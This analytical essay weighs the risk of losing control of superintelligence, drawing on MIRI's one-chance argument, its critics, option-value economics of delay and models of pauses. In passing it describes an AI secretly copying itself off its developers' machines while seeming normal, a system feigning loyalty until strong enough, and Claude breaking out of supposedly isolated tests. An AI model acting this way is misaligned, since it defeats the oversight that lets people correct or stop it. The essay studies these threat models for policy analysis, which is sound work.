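Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive the worst that people might do with AI as a tool, including war, engineered diseases and police states. They consider the loss of human control a greater and less reversible risk. In that case, the system does not follow its operators' orders, and nobody can make it do so.

Losing control isn't strictly irreversible, because people would still be alive and might regain it. Whether they could would depend on how much time they had and what power they kept. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect little time. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and in the board game Go, AI took about a year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is poor evidence about a real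 conflict, though, because a machine would need factories and power stations to run the world, and building those is much slower than computation.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more hopeful. According to Mowshowitz, Marcus argues that a superintelligence would not be certain to win a conflict with humans, because its first attack could fail and people could then fight back. A commenter on the same post pointed out that AI runs on chips that wear out, and that making new ones takes a worldwide supply chain and the knowledge of tens of millions of people, so a system that killed those people would soon lose its hardware.

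The reader's point is a fairly good reason to doubt that extinction would follow quickly. It is less reassuring about control, since a system that needed human workers could keep them working, and that need would no longer protect anyone once robots could run the whole chain. Mowshowitz thinks Marcus is wrong about the conflict, but adds that a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build the system.

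Human extinction would be irreversible in every sense. Nobody could restore humanity and nothing could replace it, so any protection has to work beforehand. Scher and colleagues think a permanent loss of control over AI would plausibly lead to extinction, either because the AI acted to prevent humans from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival.

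### Where the point of no return lies

The point of no return is the moment after which stopping no longer prevents the harm. It can come well before anyone notices the harm. For published weights, it is the first complete download by an outsider. For a system that will later take control, it might be when the system secretly copies itself to computers its developers do not know about, while it still appears to be working normally.

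There is a good practical argument for stopping work before training, as the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would do. At that point the dangerous system does not exist yet, so a government only has to prevent a project that needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which it can find and inspect. Once the system is trained, it exists as a file, and someone must protect that file from thieves and control every use of it, including use inside the company, for as long as any copy survives. A halt after training therefore depends on people being able to control the system.

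Training a superintelligence is not always the point of no return, because developers can delete a trained model. If they trained it on isolated computers, examined it and erased it, they would have done nothing irreversible, and they would have learned something they could not have learned from theory. This is true only as long as the isolation holds, which it did not in the tests where Claude broke into real computers. Developers also train current models partly by letting them act in software environments, so a model may already be doing things before its training is complete. Even when developers can safely delete a model after training, it does not follow that anyone can find a later point at which stopping would be reliably safe.

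Scher and colleagues want to halt progress well short of superintelligence, before AI can automate AI research, because systems that can do so might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so they propose a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 training operations they would allow. They accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI.

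They also identify a point of no return for governments. If powerful chips spread widely, or if many more companies learn to make them, inspectors may no longer be able to find every large training project. A government that waits for unmistakable danger before imposing a ban could then be unable to enforce it.

### The argument that there is only one chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI systems into those that could not defeat humanity and those that could. Developers can make mistakes with the weaker systems, study what went wrong and try again. But the methods they develop this way must work the first time on a system that could defeat humanity, because if they fail, nobody will be in a position to try again.

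The argument holds even if ability grows gradually. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025) compares the problem to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. Tests of the general's loyalty before that day are a poor guide to what he will do afterward, because a disloyal general has good reason to act loyal while his army is small.

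Suppose the government could read the general's mind and saw him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet. It might train him to stop thinking about coups. That training would have to keep working once he had enough soldiers, a situation in which nobody had tested it. The AI case is harder because a system that becomes able to win has probably changed in other ways too.

Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*, believes that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answered that their real disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives people more than one attempt.

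Part of the claim is true by definition. If "it" means a system with the goal of taking over and the ability to do it, nobody gets a second attempt after building one. The open question is how useful earlier attempts are as practice. According to Bensinger, MIRI thinks work on weaker systems is useful but will not be enough.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this view underrates a gradual approach. In the review Bensinger was replying to, MacAskill proposes that humans first align or control a system somewhat below human level, then work with it to do the same for a system at human level, and then work with both on the next. Unaided humans would never face a system far beyond them. MacAskill also argues that a misaligned but risk-averse system might accept a deal with humans instead of gambling on a takeover.

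Bensinger doubts both parts. An AI assistant weak enough to be safe may understand the problem no better than its makers do, or may be confidently wrong, and one capable enough to solve it may have its own reasons not to help. Taking over could also be the safer choice for an AI that humans might otherwise replace, and once an AI was strong enough to succeed, it would have little reason to keep its promises.

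In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on the exact definition, and says that the option to slow development later would be extremely valuable. He asks how anyone can be so sure that all the work on weaker systems, including work done with AI help, will fall short. The question is fair, because it is much easier to show that testing weaker systems leaves some risk than to show that it leaves disaster nearly certain.

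The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes a related criticism in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. The book sometimes argues that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present techniques, and sometimes drops the qualification about present techniques. Shlegeris has considerable sympathy for the qualified claim but doubts that it supports the unqualified one. Better techniques could greatly improve the odds that the first attempt succeeds, even though there would still be no second attempt.

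How much gradual progress helps also depends on the time between steps. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year, and he gives a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance. Bensinger notes that Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea that progress will be gradual, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30% in 2018. Christiano later said this might rise to 50% if he lost a bet on AI's progress in mathematics, and he has since lost it.

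Mowshowitz takes a middle position, arguing that even progress people call slow leaves effectively one attempt, but that plenty of clear warnings will come first. He quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's. It has taken longer, and people may be able to use the systems in between for safety research. Mowshowitz considers this a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years, not decades.

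"One chance" may even understate the danger, because the first system able to defeat humanity would not be the last. If there were twenty successive generations of such systems, each with an independent 1% chance that the safety methods fail fatally, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Dividing the same progress into forty smaller steps would leave the total at about 18% if the risk at each step fell by half, to 0.5%. If it fell to 0.25%, the total would be about 10%.

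These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if halving a step cuts its risk by more than half. MacAskill has reason to expect this because each generation would help check a successor only slightly stronger than itself. Bensinger expects developers to keep applying shallow repairs that hide the same underlying fault, in which case smaller steps would do little to reduce the total risk.

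In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than ability will. They would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient than remake society around superintelligence or defend the status quo.

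On this view, a very able system becomes powerful only as companies and governments give it money, machines and authority, and they can do that slowly and change their minds along the way. This is a strong reply where power depends on permission, but it is weaker against a system that could take what it needed, for instance by breaking into other people's computers. Developers have also been quick to give permission. Bensinger recalls that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and that companies then hurried to connect their strongest systems to the internet.

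### Evidence that would favour each side

Weaker systems can provide evidence about the dispute, though nobody can settle it by watching a superintelligent system fail. Developers regularly train bad behaviours out of models, and one test is whether these repairs last. The case for repeated correction improves if the same methods keep working on much stronger models, in situations that the developers did not foresee, while MIRI's case improves if old faults return with each generation. Bensinger's example of a shallow repair is a model that behaved well until its users switched to Portuguese.

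Researchers could also test MacAskill's chain directly. They could plant known faults in a strong model, ask people working with a weaker model to find them, then repeat the test with a wider gap between the two models. A steady success rate would support the chain, while a collapse at a certain gap would show that a step of that size is too large.

Evidence about sudden changes in practical ability already leans towards MIRI's view. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy hacking range shows that smooth progress on general benchmarks can coincide with an abrupt change in what a model can do. The jump is not evidence that the stronger model has worse aims, so it supports only half of the one-chance argument. The disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute over Claude's improved behaviour is relevant to the other half. If newer models behave well even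 when they have no sign that anyone is testing them, the evidence from weaker systems is worth more than MIRI allows.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the most telling evidence would come from workplaces. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. There should be time to correct many mistakes if that gap persists and organisations keep people in charge of important decisions long after AI could make them, but much less if it closes and organisations hand over those decisions within months.

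Some people are relying on AI to solve the safety problem. Bensinger asks them to say in advance what result would convince them that the plan was failing, and how much time governments would then have to act. MIRI should likewise say which successes with weaker systems would lead it to lower its estimate of the danger.

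## What it is worth to wait for more evidence

Most of the evidence that could settle these disputes does not exist yet. Keeping a ban in place gives researchers time to gather it, but in the meantime everyone goes without any benefits a safe superintelligence would have brought. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1970s. Their main result favours waiting when a step is irreversible and more will be known later. The result can fail when people can learn only by taking the step, or when waiting also rules out some choices permanently.

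### The value of an open choice

Arrow and Fisher published this result in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published a closely related one the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates Arrow and Fisher's result in its simplest form.

A planner can develop a tract of land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide later whether to develop it. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in either use, but the planner will find out before the later decision.

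Let B0 be the later benefit of preserved land and B1 the later benefit of developed land. A planner who preserves the land for now and chooses after learning the facts can expect E[max(B0, B1)], the average benefit of whichever use turns out better. A planner who commits today to a later use can expect only max(E[B0], E[B1]), the larger of the two average benefits. The first amount is never smaller, because a planner who knows the facts can choose at least as well as one who doesn't. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, or the option value of waiting.

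Even a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average results should want this gain. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis sets out three conditions for it: the future must be uncertain, the step must be irreversible, and waiting must bring a chance to learn. If people could easily restore developed land, the planner could build, look at the result and undo it. If nothing new were going to emerge, the planner would face the same choice later, having lost time.

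Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts replaced uncertain future benefits with their average. An AI company would make the same mistake if it deployed a system because the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm, without considering what it could learn by waiting.

### A worked example

Suppose a company could build and deploy a superintelligent system today, but the deployment could never be undone. A safe system would bring the world 100 units of benefit, and an unsafe one would do 1,000 units of harm. The experts think the design is 95% likely to be safe. The expected value of building now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

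The company could instead wait for one period while researchers examine the design. Suppose the delay reduces the project's value by 3%, and the research has an 80% chance of exposing an unsafe design. If the company drops the project whenever that happens, it will build only one in five unsafe designs, and waiting is worth 0.97 × (95 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000) = 82.5. Building now also has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth almost twice as much.

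All of that gain comes from learning. If the research could not expose an unsafe design, the company would make the same bet one period later, which would be worth 0.97 × 45 = 43.7. But the two choices break even when the research has only about a 3% chance of exposing an unsafe design, because the possible loss is so large compared with the value lost by waiting.

Research can also make a safe design look unsafe, but in this example that would have to happen very often before waiting became a mistake. Even if it happened to 40% of safe designs, and the company dropped them for good, waiting would still be slightly better, at 45.6.

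There are two ways to measure what waiting adds. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, which gives 82.5 − 43.7 = 38.8. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure, from investment theory, subtracts the value of the best decision the company could make now, which gives 82.5 − 45 = 37.5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two measures, which Fisher had argued were formally equivalent. Quasi-option value captures the value of learning, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure captures the net value of waiting. Here they differ by 1.3, the value lost through the delay itself. A government deciding whether to keep a ban needs the net figure because it accounts for that loss.

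Waiting also stops being worthwhile at some point. If the company finds no problem in the first period, the chance that the design is safe rises to about 99%. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would still be worthwhile, because waiting for it is worth 94 and building immediately is worth 88.5. After two clean searches, the chance of safety is about 99.8%, and the company should build, because building is worth 97.7 and waiting again is worth only 96.4.

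Suppose instead that the company can withdraw the system after deployment, that ordinary use reveals an unsafe system 80% of the time, and that the operators then stop it after 5% of the full loss. Building now is worth 95 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 83, slightly more than waiting. This calculation assumes that use and research would miss the same faults. If each caught 80% of what the other missed, the best choice would be to wait and then deploy reversibly, which is worth about 90. But waiting would then add only 7, compared with 37 when deployment is irreversible. People who expect mistakes with AI to be repairable are therefore reasoning soundly from that premise when they see little point in a long ban.

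A careless rival can also make waiting the worse choice. Suppose a rival may build first if the company waits, and the rival's system is only 85% likely to be safe. That system is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65. If r is the chance that the rival builds first, waiting is worth 82.5 × (1 − r) − 65 × r, which falls below 45 once r passes about 25%.

| Situation | Build now | Wait one period |
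|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and research exposes 80% of unsafe designs | 45 | 82.5 |
| Irreversible, and research exposes none | 45 | 43.7 |
| Operators can withdraw the system after 5% of the loss | 83 | 82.5 |
| Irreversible, with a 50% chance that a careless rival builds first | 45 | 8.7 |

The argument for hurrying depends on the rival being careless. If the rival's system were as safe as the company's, it would be worth 45 to the world, and waiting would be better at any r below 1. The argument also assumes that building first stops the rival. If the rival would deploy its system anyway, the company would only add a second danger. A moratorium that bound everyone would lower r if states complied with it.

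### Whether more learning always favours waiting

It seems natural that the more people expect to learn, the less they should commit themselves now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for an all-or-nothing step that settles everything afterwards. Better information doesn't make such a step more valuable, since nobody can act on it later, and it can only raise the value of waiting. Epstein found the same for a planner who can pave any share of some farmland. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave today.

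For other partial choices, the effect can go either way. In one of Epstein's examples, a person spreads a fixed sum of wealth over three periods. Spending is irreversible because money spent now can't be invested later. If the person will soon know more about investment returns, they have a reason to save more so they can use that knowledge. But the knowledge also makes the future look better, so they can afford to spend more today. The outcome depends on the person's relative risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike a gamble over a given share of their wealth. Better information leads to more saving if this number is below 1, less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

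Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use today may cause damage later, which is closer to the case of AI. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how strongly people build up reserves against an uncertain future. For the kind of preferences in Epstein's savings example, this condition again requires relative risk aversion below 1. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists generally recognise, except for people who strongly resist shifting consumption between periods.

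An irreversible decision to deploy the first superintelligent system is close to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's clear result covers it, and the prospect of better evidence is not a reason to deploy sooner. The ambiguity matters for smaller decisions, such as how strong a system short of superintelligence to allow, or how much an economy should depend on AI. A government that expects good evidence soon might reasonably allow stronger systems and more dependence on AI in the meantime.

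Epstein also assumes that information arrives over time whatever anyone decides. This may be the theory's least realistic assumption when applied to AI.

### When people learn only by building

If researchers could learn about a superintelligent system only by deploying it, waiting would have no option value. In the worked example, waiting would then be worth 43.7 and building now 45. The company would discover after deployment whether the experts had been right, when it was too late to act on the knowledge. The decision would depend only on whether 95% confidence was enough, and a ban meant to last until better evidence arrived would never end.

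If the company could withdraw the system, the same assumption would favour building now. That would be worth 83, while building one period later would be worth only 0.97 × 83 = 80.5, because waiting would just delay what the company learns from building the system.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) examined proposals to delay the adoption of AI until people properly understand its harms. He found that if regulators learn about harms from real use, the best policy is generally to adopt AI faster, so that problems surface and regulators can react. The case for faster adoption is even stronger when society can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers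 as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a more cautious conclusion. In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology, and society learns about its risks over time. The best path is gradual, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress should slow adoption down, even though it also increases the potential benefits. Companies that do not bear all the harm they cause will not choose the right pace on their own. A single rule for every sector would help but would generally not be enough.

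The two results differ mainly because knowledge comes with time in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and from adoption in Gans's. People probably learn about AI in both ways. Nobody could have worked out in a laboratory how schoolchildren would use chatbots, and METR's reviewers drew some of their confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 from its weeks in public use. But learning from adoption is an argument for speed only if society can survive the harms and respond to them, as it can in these cases. Gans seems to accept this limit. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary, called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

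The Statement's signers can also use part of this argument. Their ban would still allow weaker systems, so people would keep learning from using them. MacAskill and MIRI disagree about whether that learning is relevant to superintelligence.

### Gan's model of pauses and safety research

Research can make a design safer as well as show whether it is safe. Suppose one period's work raises the chance that the company's design is safe from 95% to 97%, but no test can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. Waiting is then worth 0.97 × (97 − 30) = 65, against 45 for building now.

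Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models improvement of this kind in detail. In the model, an AI company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe modeled is an irreversible loss of human control.

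Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up month by month for as long as the model is running. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far ability rises and not on how long the rise takes. In symbols, the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × f] × e^(−S)

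where F is the ability of the best model, f is the speed at which that ability is rising, h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Slowing down therefore has a cost of its own. If safety research achieved nothing, a company that took twice as long over the same progress would run the same step hazard and more state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a rule that held capability research to a small share of computing power would in that case raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Delay reduces danger mainly because of what the company learns about safety in the extra time. (A pause at the very start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even with useless research, because the company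 would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the dangerous levels faster.)

How much a pause helps depends on when it comes. If the company afterwards follows the same path as before, each month of pause reduces the total hazard by about m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, so the first month of pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

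The value then falls, and it is negative from month 15.9. By then the current model is itself dangerous to keep running, and there is little future hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. Moving all the capability researchers' computing power into safety work during the pause extends the useful period only to month 16.7. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, so a government that waited for alarming signs before calling a pause could easily be too late.

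Gan's main proposal is "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

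Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan asks how low its productivity could be before the plan failed. The plan succeeds if the company keeps the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling, roughly 1.6% per company, without falling more than a year behind. This requires enough safety knowledge to cut the strongest model's hazard by a factor of about 57. No plan can do this within 30 months if productivity is below 0.57 of the scenario's central value. Learn-then-replay works if productivity is at least 0.69 of that value.

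| Policy | Safety research productivity | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.00 | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay with all spare power in safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1.00 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with some power for customers | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The fall from 75% to 8% largely follows from Gan's inputs, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls them "judgments, not estimates". They include the 75% itself and the assumption that a system of government caps on risk would cut it to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates from this drop that safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger each month. Someone who doubts that a month of research could achieve this has no reason to believe the 8%. Other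 forecasters start much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that outsiders can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the most capable model exists. In the main scenario, early safety knowledge protects later models fully. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models grew stronger, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than the central value. MIRI raises this possibility when it argues that methods developed on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

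Gan's distinction between the hazards is more robust than the percentages. A pause that only stops progress, while everyone keeps using the latest model, leaves the state hazard in place. An early pause with serious safety research is worth far more than a late one without it. The Statement calls for a prohibition but not for research, which on Gan's account would provide most of the benefit.

### What delay costs

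Waiting for more evidence also has victims. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes, most of which a safe superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

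His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

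The more useful calculation allows for delay. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r, while people go on dying at the present rate. The best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m1 the rate after it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces the following waits.

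| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Research cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The best wait is longest when research moves at a moderate speed, because very slow research barely reduces the risk and very fast research soon makes it low enough to launch. Under the formula, whenever some delay is best, the risk at launch is the same whatever the starting risk was. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance that everyone dies has fallen to about 19%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, that figure is about 3%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier model, also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept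 even larger risks.

Bostrom counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer, and he notes his earlier finding that, on that view, very long delays can be justified if they reduce the risk of extinction. In a preface to the online version, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. Some critics object to the whole exercise. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of speed anyway. Someone in the thread replied that concern for existing people is one part of a sensible view and deserves study by itself.

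That answer is fair. Advocates of a ban do have to count the people who die waiting, but those deaths don't settle the matter in favour of speed. In the worked example, waiting remains better as long as the delay loses less than 47% of the value of a safe system. If the period of waiting lasted a year, less than 1% of the world's population would die during it. The losses fall very unevenly. Someone with a year to live loses nearly everything in a two-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old loses little and gains a safer launch.

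Bostrom agrees that a pause is often worthwhile, but he would have it come late. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has deployed it, because researchers could then study the real system in confinement and use its abilities to help them. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point faster than companies otherwise would and then stop for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The Statement's ban on development would rule out this plan.

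Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that a late pause is much better. When Gan assumed that safety research would become three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge would fade, the best time to start a pause moved from the beginning to month 9. Waiting until then lowered the risk by only three points more than pausing at once. Bostrom's windfall could be larger. But his model assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch, so a system under study is harmless, whereas Gan's adds risk for every month the system runs. Claude's break-ins during supposedly isolated tests support Gan's assumption. The safest time to pause therefore depends on whether laboratories can contain the system they are studying.

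Bostrom also considers regulators who don't know how risky a system is but can test it repeatedly. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. Tests of this quality mainly catch very risky systems. The best plan is then to adjust the launch date to the results, launching earlier after a run of passes and later after failures. A ban can allow for this if it ends when the evidence is good enough rather than on a fixed date. Related work on speed limits that adapt to what people have learned extends the idea to development itself.

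Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause might close off choices that option-value reasoning assumes waiting would keep open. Computing power and methods could keep improving during a ban, so that progress was explosive once the ban ended. The work could move to secret or military projects. Enforcement might need such extensive surveillance that governments became more totalitarian. A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Each time the launch date approached, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors would have their own reasons to do the same.

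The worked example can include the chance of an accidental permanent ban. If a permanent ban is worth nothing and the company would otherwise learn as much as before, waiting is better than building now as long as the chance of a permanent ban is below about 45%. That limit is high, but it depends on how much people learn. If research exposed only 10% of unsafe designs instead of 80%, the limit would drop to about 7%.

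## How sure a verdict must be before an irreversible step

Once waiting stops being worthwhile, someone has to decide whether the experts are sure enough. That depends mostly on how much the world would lose if they were wrong and whether operators could still stop the system. It also depends on the chance of a mistake in the experts' reasoning, which they usually leave out of their stated estimates.

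### The confidence threshold

Let p be the probability that a system is safe, B the gain if it is safe, and L the loss if it is not. Going ahead is worth p × B − (1 − p) × L on average. If doing without the system is worth zero, going ahead is better whenever p is greater than

L / (B + L)

This is the confidence threshold. Doctors can use the same formula to decide how likely a disease must be before they treat a patient for it.

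With the worked example's gain of 100 and loss of 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. The experts were 95% sure, so their verdict passes. In the reversible version, where operators stop 80% of unsafe systems after 5% of the loss, the expected loss is 240 and the threshold is 240/340, or about 71%. The gap of 20 percentage points is the confidence margin, the extra confidence needed because nobody can undo the step.

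| Loss if the system is unsafe | Threshold if the step is irreversible | Threshold if operators can usually stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

In the bottom row, the tolerable risk is 0.1% for an irreversible step and 0.4% for a reversible one, so irreversibility still makes the standard about four times as strict. The margin between the thresholds looks negligible only because both are close to 100%.

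The formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead. If the company could instead wait for the research in the worked example, going ahead now would be better only if the experts were already more than 99.6% sure. A 91% threshold is therefore right for a now-or-never choice but much too low if useful research is still available.

People also disagree about the size of the loss. The economist Jones modelled a choice between faster growth from AI and a risk of extinction, and found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds very little, and the acceptable risk is around 2% or less. Two people who agree on every fact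 about a system could therefore require different levels of confidence that it won't cause extinction, one 67% and the other 98%.

### Mistakes in the argument for safety

The threshold applies to the real probability of safety, but an expert report gives the probability of safety if its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how large the difference can be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

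P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

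Arguments may fail more often than one time in 1,000. In the database that Ord and colleagues cite, journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed.

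A verdict can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

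Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collider in Brookhaven, New York, could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. But the analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have had a 0.3% chance of failing.

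The safety argument for the collider did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers can exist only where planets have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion a year, but the people who approved the collider could not have known that correcting the flaw would lower the estimate.

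Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole. Physicists published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

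The collider has since run for years without harm, but this does not show whether the caution was excessive, because the same result would have been almost certain if the risk had been one in a million.

Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, doubt will usually raise the estimate because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues might be mistaken too, but they reply that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the estimate in their example would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

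### The lowest risk a verdict can establish

The same correction applies to superintelligence. Suppose later evidence overturns 5% of safety verdicts of this kind, and the chance of catastrophe in those cases is 20%. The real risk is then at least 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, even if the experts put it at one in a million or zero.

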